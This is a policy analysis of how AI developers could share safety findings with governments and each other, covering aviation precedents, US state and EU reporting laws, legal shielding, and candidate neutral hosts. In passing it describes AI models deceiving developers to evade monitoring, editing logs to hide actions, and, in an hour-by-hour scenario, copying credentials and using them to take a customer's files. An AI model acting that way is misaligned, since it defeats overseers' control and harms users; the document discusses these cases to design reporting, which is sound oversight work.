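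According to the review, the exchange costs about $1 million a month to run, so a year of it would use up more than CAISI's entire budget. CISA stopped sharing classified indicators with companies after deciding that the results didn't justify the money and staff. It shared 2,315 in 2023 and none in 2024.

#### Did the 2015 Act itself help?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Cybersecurity* (July 2025) that actions under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. GAO said that companies previously had no readily available way to share, and that the Act led to automated tools. It also listed barriers that agencies had been reporting for years.

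GAO's verdict is favourable, but GAO did not estimate what companies would have shared without the Act. The Congressional Research Service adds that DHS was already working on the exchange under other legal powers, so the tools might have become available without the Act.

The lapse of autumn 2025 should have provided a better test. DHS kept the exchange online, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025), so the legal protection disappeared while the technology stayed the same. Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials, executives and experts worried that the government might be receiving less information from businesses, but it gave no count, and the inspector general's figures stop at 2024. The rest of the evidence consists of impressions, such as that of Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, who had noticed little change.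 A monthly count of indicators from companies before and after 1 October 2025 would be much stronger evidence, and DHS could presumably produce one.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Aviation's greatest advantage is its number of reporters. If NASA publishes an airline first officer's account of mishearing a controller, thousands of people could have written it. The Frontier Model Forum's pilot program had six firms. A member that received an anonymous warning could rule itself out, leaving five possible senders. If only two of those five used the kind of filter the warning described, a guess would be right half the time.

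The flaw itself could also reveal the sender. Rivals need the prompts to test their own models, but they could also try them on everyone else's public models. If four models failed and one had already been fixed, they could make a good guess at who found the problem. Removing the prompts would protect the sender better, but the warning would then be of little use. Even if a neutral host removes names, the sender is easier to identify among six companies than among all the pilots in an industry.

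NASA's timetable would also need to change. Five working days is a reasonable time to screen a report about a confusing chart, but a long time to screen one about a jailbreak that criminals are using, though NASA does prioritize urgent reports.

Competition is another difference. A pilot who reports a mistake gives nothing away to a rival airline, and the pilot's employer doesn't have to approve the report. A developer's lawyers would review its warning before it went to companies that sell competing models. NASA notes the same problem in the reporting programmes that individual airlines run, where organisations may be tempted to suppress information that puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

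Security companies also compete, and some still share a great deal of information, but it is mostly about attackers. The company that supplied most of the exchange's indicators in 2024 was passing on signs of attacks, which made it look useful without suggesting that its customers were at fault. A developer that reports the pathogen jailbreak admits that its own product is dangerous. The exchange's record is therefore some evidence of how developers might report attempts to steal their models, but much weaker evidence of how they would report the models' faults.

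Aviation is the more encouraging comparison. Reynard found that more than 70% of reports involved human error, and that most reporters frankly admitted their own mistakes. People will evidently describe their own failures to a government body if they trust its promises. But the promises suited individual pilots, and the FAA's four conditions would be awkward to apply to a company.

The developer with the pathogen jailbreak warned others two days after finding it, so it would easily meet the ten-day deadline. The flaw was inadvertent, but the developer deliberately kept selling the model until the fix was ready. Five years without a violation is a fair requirement for one pilot, but a hard one for a company with thousands of employees and a new model every few months. The FAA can also still find that a pilot broke the rules. A pilot who keeps flying may not mind that much, but a company would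 expect the finding to be used against it in lawsuits.

The FAA was also unusually well placed to make promises, because it controlled the penalty pilots feared most, losing their licences. It could bind itself with a single regulation. No American agency is in that position in AI. If the Commerce Department made the same promise about reports to CAISI, the FTC and Florida's attorney general could still bring their own cases.

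## Should findings be shielded when reporting is becoming compulsory?

Shielding a finding means stopping regulators or courts from using it against the developer that shared it. A narrow shield still makes sense, because the reporting laws passed so far cover few of the findings developers would want to share with each other. California, New York and the European Union mostly require reports after somebody has been hurt or something important has broken. The pathogen jailbreak, which nobody has misused, falls outside all three sets of rules. But serious objections to shielding rule out the broader protection that companies would probably prefer.

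### What must developers report?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of it and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

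- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The laws define this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
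- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Only the last can apply before anyone has come to harm.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The code gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

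| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The four incidents above | The same four | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
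| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

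In both states, the penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

None of these laws restricts how reports may be used. California's emergency office may send a report to the federal government or to other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires the New York office to consider sending reports to the state's attorney general, who enforces the law. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In Europe, reports go directly to the enforcer, the AI Office, which investigates developers itself.

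New York's reporting duty was wider in the first version of the RAISE Act, which the legislature later replaced. The National Law Review lists critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model among the incidents that version covered. The pathogen jailbreak could arguably have counted as a critical failure of technical controls. Developers would also have had to report directly to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to the text on CounselStack.

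The duties may grow again. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second RAISE Act would require independent audits and give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models.

### Could federal rules replace the state duties?

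In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In mid-November, New York was still registering developers and hiring enforcers, so nothing had yet displaced its law.

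A federal standard could replace the states' reporting rules without an act of Congress. Both states can let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if its reporting requirements are at least as strict. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If CAISI's agreements count as contracts, a strict enough secrecy clause could excuse a developer from reporting an incident to California. Probably no one drafted the agreements for this purpose, but a developer's lawyers would notice this possibility.

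### The planned federal early-warning system

The system that Emil Michael is to build for the Super Intelligence Force would cover much more than the state laws do, including hacks and jailbreaks that have hurt nobody. But Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority. It is working from an accord that AI chief executives signed in September, which President Trump has called "morally binding". Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the accord includes six frontier developers and that the Force may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards.

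The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, and its recommendations are due within 120 days, by mid-February 2027. According to *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), they will reportedly cover how companies report AI incidents. Until then, developers have to guess whether reporting will be voluntary in practice. The Force's leaders have already called notification "not optional", and after the June export control order, a company may be unwilling to risk refusing.

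If the Force put its reporting rules into a guidance document, the states could accept that document in place of their own rules. The federal reporting system could then become legally binding without its own statute, because a developer that had chosen the federal route would break state law by missing a federal deadline.

### What does no duty cover?

| Finding | California and New York | European Union |
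|---|---|---|
| A pathogen jailbreak that nobody has misused | No duty | No duty |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody is injured | No duty, unless it leads to catastrophic harm | Report within five days under the code |
| A new model can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure | Not an incident | Not an incident |
| A model hides its actions from its developer during ordinary work | Report, if catastrophic risk has materially increased | No duty, unless serious harm or a breach follows |
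| An engineer suspects this but can't confirm it | Unclear | No duty |

Some of these findings may also appear in other required reports. Large developers must send both states summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. But a quarterly summary would be a slow way to report a working jailbreak, and it wouldn't need to include the prompts.

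Compulsory reports also go to officials rather than to other developers. Neither state law requires the officials to warn those developers, and the yearly reports that the states will publish contain only anonymous totals. If Anthropic found a jailbreak that also worked on Google DeepMind's models, it could comply with both laws without Google DeepMind learning about the jailbreak.

A voluntary channel is most useful for weak signals. Suppose an engineer notices that a model's written reasoning has started to leave out steps. This may be a harmless side effect of a change in training. But if engineers at three companies notice it in the same month, it looks more like a general problem with how developers train models, and the monitors that rely on that reasoning may be failing everywhere. No sensible law could require companies to report every such oddity, and an official who received them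 all would struggle to pick out the ones that matter.

### Does compulsion make frank sharing rarer?

For the four incidents in the state laws, compulsory reporting mostly removes the need to shield findings. A developer that has to tell the government about an incident anyway loses little by telling an institute too. It also now risks a penalty for staying silent, which gives it a reason to report that it didn't have when reporting depended on goodwill.

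Problems arise just outside those four. Suppose that on 3 March an engineer suspects a model of editing its own logs to hide what it did. On 5 March the developer warns the community, describing the evidence and its doubts. The developer confirms the suspicion on 20 March and reports to New York the next day. The attorney general could argue that the warning proves the developer had a reasonable belief on 5 March, which would have made the report due on 8 March. If the developer had told nobody, there would be less evidence of when it knew.

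SB 53 and the RAISE Act create two more risks of this kind. A large developer breaks both laws if it fails to follow its own published safety framework, or if it makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk that was not reasonable and in good faith. A candid warning that mentions a skipped test could therefore be an admission of a violation, even if no incident has occurred.

These risks are real but limited. A million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Both laws let a developer amend its report, so a cautious company could file early, state its doubts and correct the details later. Pilots still report near misses to NASA even though its scheme excludes accidents. This is mildly reassuring, but pilots have a protection against use of their reports that AI developers lack.

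Compulsory reporting will probably make developers less frank, especially about findings that might or might not be reportable, such as suspected deception by a model. Nobody has measured this effect. The first yearly report from California's emergency office to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. These reports will show how many incidents the offices reviewed. The Frontier Model Forum would also have to publish its own count before anyone could tell whether voluntary warnings had fallen.

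### The case against shielding

A company could use a shield to avoid accountability for misconduct. For example, a developer that has ignored its engineers' complaints about a biology filter for months might hear that the FTC is asking questions and send the community a long, frank account of everything it did. If the law forbids regulators to use the account or anything derived from it, the developer's lawyers can challenge each later question as derived from the account, and a fuller account would let them challenge more questions.

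American prosecutors have lost an important case this way. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress under immunity and was later convicted. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside his convictions because trial witnesses might have drawn on that testimony, and prosecutors then dropped the case.

Shielding findings would also make it harder for injured people to prove their case. Suppose somebody uses the pathogen jailbreak on 12 March, while the developer is still selling the model, and people fall ill. Their lawyers need to prove that the company knew of the danger, and they could do so with the one-page warning of 5 March. Without it, they would have to piece together what the company knew from whatever internal records a court made it produce, and they might not know what to ask for. The public also has an interest in knowing which companies sell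 products they know to be unsafe, and no trust community could claim to represent that interest.

Shielding could also make an institute too lenient with developers. The UK institute's staff might see a pattern of carelessness at one company and say nothing, because a referral could make them lose access to the next model. A use restriction would spare them that uncomfortable decision by forbidding the referral. The institute has published unflattering results about OpenAI's models, which suggests that it hasn't been too lenient so far, though a test result is easier to publish than an accusation of misconduct.

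*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written by the state's own expert advisers, recommended a system for reporting harmful events, partly so that existing authorities could deal with the risks it uncovered. Regulators can't do that if they are allowed to read the reports but must ignore them.

### How narrow would a shield have to be?

The usual reply is to protect the report but not the underlying facts. Regulators could still demand the developer's logs, emails and test results, and injured people could still sue. The state laws already preserve other remedies. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) provides that the RAISE Act does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and SB 53 has a similar clause.

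American hospitals have worked under a rule of this kind since 2005. Federal law protects the analyses they send to patient safety organisations, which study medical errors, but not patients' medical records. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use that law to withhold error reports that state law already required it to make. An AI shield should have the same limit. If SB 53, the RAISE Act or the AI Act requires a report, sending a copy to the community shouldn't protect it.

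This reply works well against laundering as long as the shield doesn't cover everything derived from the report. But developers also fear that a report will tip off regulators, and the obvious way to prevent that is to ban derived evidence. One compromise would forbid the institute to refer a finding and forbid regulators to use their copy of it, but require the developer to prove that a later investigation came from the finding. Some tips would still reach regulators, but that seems better than letting a company end an investigation by confessing.

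Excluding crimes and serious harm from the protection, as aviation does with crimes and accidents, would deal with the worst cases. If people had fallen ill from the pathogen, their lawyers could obtain the warning. But if the exclusion depends on later harm, the developer can't be sure of the protection when it needs it, because on 5 March it can't know whether somebody will misuse the jailbreak on 12 March. A fairer version would exclude warnings sent after the developer knew of serious harm and keep protecting earlier ones unless the developer then failed to act. Victims would still lose the early warning as evidence in many cases, and no wording of the rule can avoid that completely.

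It would be more useful to set a deadline for the developer's conduct than for the shield itself. A company might keep the protection only if it warned others within ten days of finding a flaw and, within an agreed period, fixed the flaw or restricted the model. A shield that expired after six months would do little for a developer, because lawsuits often begin later than that, and its lawyers would treat the warning as unprotected from the start.

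None of this stops an institute from becoming too lenient, but employees are a partial check. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to sign contracts that prevent staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. These staff would often write the warnings themselves. A community's confidentiality agreement would need an exception for them, and developers would have to accept that secrecy would be incomplete. The rule covers dangers from the employee's own company, so an engineer who reported a danger after reading a rival's warning might not have the same protection.

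Whether even a narrow shield is worthwhile depends on how much more developers would share because of it. Suppose they would share 20 serious findings a year with a government member present and no shield. If a shield raised that to 60, other developers would gain 40 warnings, and regulators would lose the use of the original 20. Many people would accept that trade. If the shield raised the number only to 22, the public would give up the same evidence for two more warnings. These figures are invented, and no study has estimated the real ones.

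### Has goodwill delivered?

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to share information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024.

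The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Belonging to the Forum may help, but its members are also large companies that were among the first to sign.

The study is a poor guide to confidential sharing. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and they acknowledge that a company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. A developer that privately warned officials about every jailbreak could have scored zero for doing so. The study's more useful finding is that the White House created no way to check whether companies kept their promises, so neither the public nor other companies could tell.

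Companies' own safety frameworks have a similar weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the low scores. Some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and many used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions.

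These scores measure what companies wrote, and their practice may be better or worse. They also predate most of the pressure that SB 53 creates. Because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a new reason to keep the wording vague. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

Voluntary cooperation has given the two institutes real access and led to some exchange of warnings between companies. But outsiders have been unable to check most of this, and California's legislature cited developers' inconsistent reporting as a reason to make reporting compulsory. A community that asks for a legal shield should therefore offer something outsiders can check, such as how many warnings its members sent, how many days passed between discovery and warning, and how often recipients could reproduce the problem. The Forum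 could publish these figures now without revealing any prompts.

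## Which form of participation would protect disclosure best?

Combining compulsory reporting of incidents that cause serious harm with a confidential channel for near misses would probably protect disclosure best. A neutral host would run the confidential channel and send the institutes edited reports. Developers would lose a few hours and some useful advice from the government, and none of the obvious candidates for host is ready.

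The simpler alternatives are full membership, observer status, named liaison staff, and a neutral host without a compulsory channel alongside it. They differ mainly in which records the government would have on file if someone requested them.

### What would each arrangement do with a warning?

#### Full membership

As a full member, an institute gets the same report as the developers at the same time, with the sender's name, the prompts and any remarks about who knew what. Its specialists can reply immediately with what they have seen in their own tests.

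If a regulator requests or subpoenas the institute's copy, the institute has the full report to hand over. In the United States, the 2015 Act would limit what the regulator could do with any cyber threat indicators in the report, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act. If officials classify CAISI's analysis of the finding, American members may have to stop discussing it with British members.

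The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already runs a group, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, whose members include federal agencies, companies and international partners. Its playbook (CISA, 2025) explains how members can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, what protects that information and what the agency does with it. The playbook deals with the cybersecurity of AI systems, an area where companies have the least to hide.

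The August 2026 Oman Observer opinion piece *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* proposes a bolder arrangement, in which technical leaders from the AI companies would meet the government's top intelligence and security officials every week to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities. Such a council could act quickly on weak signals, but a developer that remembers the export control order of June 2026 would be careful about what it disclosed there.

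Full membership is most fragile when people change jobs or receive new instructions. An official who promised in May not to pass on a warning may have a different boss by November, as CAISI's staff did.

#### Observer status

An observer sees only what members choose to show it, so a subpoena yields less and officials have less material for a secret analysis. But the observer's notes are government records, and the observer can still pass on anything it remembers as a tip.

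If the institute were only an observer, members would soon learn to settle sensitive matters before it joined the call. The institute might then think it knew what developers were telling each other when it had heard only the harmless part. In an emergency, someone would also have to decide to invite the observer, probably after consulting lawyers. Observer status makes sense as a trial period because it lets people get to know each other, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement.

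#### Named liaison staff

A community could admit two or three named officials instead of a whole institute. They would read full reports, keep them on a separate system and promise not to pass them to regulators. METR (2026), the independent evaluator, says it limits access to information by sorting it into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

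This would discourage casual tips, because a leak could have come from only a few people. It would offer much less protection against a subpoena, which a private agreement can't override. The agreement could at least require the officer to warn the developer in time to object. A statute that bound every later recipient, like Australia's limited use rules, would protect the developer far better. Classification is also awkward, because an officer who thinks a finding should be secret has to show it to someone with the power to classify it.

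Three people can't judge every danger. To assess the pathogen jailbreak they would need a biologist, who may well work in another department, and each specialist they consult is another person who knows what was disclosed. An officer might also learn that a developer was ignoring a flaw that could kill people. Few governments would accept a rule that forbade the officer to tell anyone.

#### A neutral host

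Developers send full reports to the host, which passes the technical details to other developers and gives the institutes a version without identifying details. NASA does the host's job in aviation. The institutes can send their own warnings back through the host.

A regulator that subpoenas the institute gets only the edited version. The regulator can also subpoena the host, and a private host has no special right to refuse, so the host's best protection is to keep very little information. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, so the host would have to delete names on a schedule it had set beforehand.

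US officials gain no new power to classify a developer's finding when it passes through a private host, but they could ask the host to keep it from foreign members. A host with no products to sell or government contracts to lose would find it easier to refuse than OpenAI or Anthropic did.

With only a handful of developers, recipients may guess the sender anyway. The host would also hold everyone's worst findings in one place. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that a compromise of such a system could increase risk, and recommends securing it as a high-value asset.

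#### Two channels

Here the host handles only near misses, and it still protects those reports. When an incident causes serious harm, the developer must send a full report under its own name to an authority that can act on it. A regulator needs no subpoena to get that report, and officials may well classify parts of it.

Regulators would still learn about near misses. Bommasani and colleagues note that a reporting system can send summaries of common problems to enforcement agencies as well as to industry and the public.

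The weak point is deciding which channel a case belongs in. A developer has a reason to call every incident a near miss, and an apparent near miss can turn out to have been something worse. The rules would have to specify when a developer must move a case from one channel to the other, and whether the earlier confidential report counts against the developer.

People disagree about whether reporting makes lawsuits more likely. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that reporting could open companies to litigation. Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit, replies that a well-designed system reduces the risk, because a company that is sued has to show that it acted reasonably. Both could be right about different companies, since a developer would want a jury to see its report if it had warned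 others within two days, but not if it had waited two months.

### A copied credential, hour by hour

Suppose a developer is testing a new model on a programming task. At 09:00, the model finds login credentials for a cloud storage service in a log file and copies them into its own notes without being asked. An alarm sounds at 10:00. By 11:00, engineers have stopped the test, cancelled the credentials and found no sign that the model used them. Three other developers use the testing software that wrote the log file, so their models could do the same thing today.

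| Time | Full membership | Neutral host |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 12:00 | The developer sends every member the logs, with an engineer's remark that the team had meant to remove the credentials in August | The developer sends the same report to the host |
| 12:30 | The institute replies that it has seen another model hide credentials in a second place, and says where | An analyst at the host phones the engineer with questions |
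| 14:00 | Two other developers have found copied credentials in that second place and cancelled them | The host sends developers the technical details without the sender's name, and sends the institute a summary |
| 16:00 | The institute's director briefs a superior and names the developer | The institute asks where the model kept the credentials, and the host passes the question on |
| 18:00 | No change | The institute gets its answer and mentions the second hiding place, and the host alerts the developers |
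| Wednesday 10:00 | A regulator that has heard about the briefing asks for the report and gets it, including the engineer's remark | The regulator asks for the institute's report and gets the summary |
| 15:00 | The developer discovers that the model used the credentials on Tuesday to copy a customer's files | The developer makes the same discovery |
| 15:30 | The institute's specialists, who know the case, join the developer's call | No official knows which developer is involved, so it has to explain everything from the beginning |

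On Tuesday, full membership is clearly better. The other developers get the warning two hours sooner and hear about the second hiding place five and a half hours sooner, because the institute saw the logs and recognised the problem.

Delays like these can matter when a model is still active. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July 2026 and took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. At that average pace, a two-hour delay would allow 300 or more further actions.

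But the timetable depends on the developer sending the same report at noon in both cases. If its lawyers know that an official will read the report, they may want to review it first and will surely delete the remark about August. If the review takes more than two hours, the other developers get the basic warning sooner through the host.

The host helps most on Wednesday morning. The regulator with the full report has the developer's name and its admission that it postponed a fix. The regulator with the summary would have to send the host a legal demand to learn the name. That demand might succeed on Wednesday, because the host still needs the name to ask the developer questions, but it would probably fail a month later if the host had deleted the name on schedule.

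By Wednesday afternoon the advantage has shifted again, because there is now a real victim and the developer has no official who knows the case. A host could reduce this problem with an emergency rule that let it connect the developer directly to a named officer at the institute. Under the two-channel arrangement, the developer would have to identify itself to the authorities at this point anyway, but the compulsory channel would need to cover more kinds of incident than California's or New York's law does, because nobody has been injured.

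### How do the five compare?

| | Exposure to enforcement | Risk of classification | Speed in an emergency | Value of what government gives back | Accountability to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership | High | High | Fast | High | Low; officials know, but have promised not to act |
| Observer status | Medium | Medium | Slow for the institute | Medium | Low |
| Named liaison staff | Medium; low with a statute | Medium | Fast | High | Low, unless the rules allow referrals when lives are at risk |
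| Neutral host | Low | Low | A few hours slower | Medium | Medium, if the host publishes figures |
| Two channels | High for serious harm, low for near misses | High for serious harm, low for near misses | Fast for serious harm, slower for near misses | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried all five with AI developers. Exposure to enforcement deserves the most weight for near misses, because a developer shares only when it expects to gain more than it risks, and the institute can't give useful advice about reports it never receives. For serious harm, accountability matters more, because people have been hurt and deserve to know why. Only the two-channel arrangement treats near misses and serious harm differently.

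Named liaison staff are the second-best option, and in Britain they might be the best. If Parliament gives the UK institute new powers, the same law could forbid liaison staff to refer near misses and bind every later recipient. The institute would then see the full logs while frightening developers less. In the United States, only Congress could bind the FTC this way, so a private host is easier to set up.

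### Who could be the host?

#### The Frontier Model Forum

The largest developers already share warnings with each other through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum reports that its legal and technical set-up protects intellectual property and keeps exchanges within antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may discuss. It has also used what members shared to write guidance on risky biological and cyber prompts, so it has some experience drawing lessons from raw reports.

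As an industry body, the Forum lacks independence. An institute that received its bulletins couldn't tell whether members had removed only the sender's name or the bad news as well. Gekker and colleagues also see gaps in who takes part, in the Forum's depth on security and in how systematically it shares information during operations. The Forum would be much more credible if an outsider compared a sample of bulletins with the original reports.

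#### An AI information sharing and analysis centre

Many industries, including finance and health care, have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, through which companies warn each other about attacks. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan asked the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to establish it.

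The centre's main weakness is that it may not exist yet. In February 2026 a senior CISA official described its status as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and didn't know when it would be ready, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In July the White House announced a separate group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). It isn't clear that either plan would cover a pathogen jailbreak.

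IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centres. IT-ISAC is one of them, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but a working organisation has obvious advantages over one still under discussion.

A government-led centre might not be neutral either. CNAS describes the planned centre as government-led and says the administration's wider approach relies heavily on the 2015 Act. A developer worried about CAISI would be reporting to a centre CAISI had helped to found.

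Legal protection is another gap. The Department of Homeland Security recently replaced a council in which industry and government discussed threats. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the replacement's charter omits the liability protections companies had valued most. An AI centre could easily lack these protections too when it starts.

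CISA is also losing influence over AI policy. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that public discussion of the Super Intelligence Force did not mention the agency, and experts told him that the Force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reported on a proposal to make CISA the lead agency for AI. This change would make CISA a natural host for the centre. It might also bring more developers' reports under the 2002 Act, which protects information about critical infrastructure.

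#### METR and other independent evaluators

An evaluator has the expertise to understand a report, and METR has experience keeping the secrets of companies that compete with each other. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

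In October 2026 METR went further at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, desks and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic being able to veto them, but Anthropic can require METR to remove information in agreed categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

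Those terms suit an evaluator better than a host. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason to edit a public report, but a host exists to give other developers useful information. To act as a host, METR would need separate terms that let it pass a jailbreak from Anthropic to Google DeepMind within hours.

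The two jobs also conflict. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants outsiders to share evidence and reasoned conclusions about risks that it can't fully disclose itself. A company may hesitate to confide a near miss to people who will soon publish a judgement of its safety. METR could divide its staff between the two jobs, but that would be hard with six people at one company, and METR would still have to answer a subpoena.

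Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough even to evaluate Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the October announcement, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke its access at will. Gyges also quoted METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. For a host, personal ties are partly an advantage, because people confide in those they know. Revocable access is a more serious problem, because a developer could withdraw it to punish a host for an unwelcome bulletin.

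Dividing the work might be the quickest solution. The Forum could keep passing technical warnings between developers, and an evaluator could write the edited version for the institutes and check the Forum's figures. The evaluator would then see each report without having to run an emergency service. Both organisations would still need funding that no single developer controls and a rule for deleting names.

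### What have researchers proposed?

Most published proposals favour a dedicated body between developers and the government, though they disagree about how much the government should see.

Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Among priorities for AI security, the experts ranked information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Their agenda recommends an AI-focused ISAC or something similar, with enforceable handling rules, restrictions on use and legal protection for good-faith reports. It also calls for regular two-way exchange with government that doesn't require companies to disclose proprietary model details directly. That sounds much more like a host than full membership, although the agenda also considers forums run by government.

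Only 14 people attended the workshop that scored the priorities, and some of the people who wrote the agenda work for companies that sell AI security services. Their ranking shows what these experts think is important, not which arrangement would bring in more reports. Their advice to put speed ahead of completeness is still useful for a host, which could send out the technical details first and finish editing the rest later. They also suggest making access depend on contributions, so that nobody receives information without sharing any.

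*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier design focused on capabilities. Developers, US agencies and other companies would use a clearinghouse to share early warnings about abilities that could threaten public safety or help defend it. This would cover the model that can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, which the 2015 Act and the state reporting laws miss. Because the clearinghouse is meant to alert the government, developers would still want limits on what agencies could do with the warnings.

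*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to notify a government agency about incidents. The agency would help change their safety and security procedures. The proposal covers models already in use, so it could provide one channel of a two-channel arrangement, but it would miss the credentials the model copied during a test. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise treats a legal duty to report and coverage of near misses as separate criteria for rating countries.

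A host that received a jailbreak would want to try it on every member's model, so it would need protection from legal action and account suspension. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends this protection, called a safe harbour, for auditors and researchers who test models in good faith, disclose problems responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could grant the host a safe harbour by contract now, without waiting for a law.

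Brundage and colleagues are much more cautious about giving developers legal protection. They warn that giving companies "something for nothing", such as broad immunity in return for shallow audits, would leave almost everybody worse off. They also want to ensure that either the developer or the auditor is liable for harm. A host's safe harbour should therefore cover the host's own testing and editing, and leave the developer responsible for its model.

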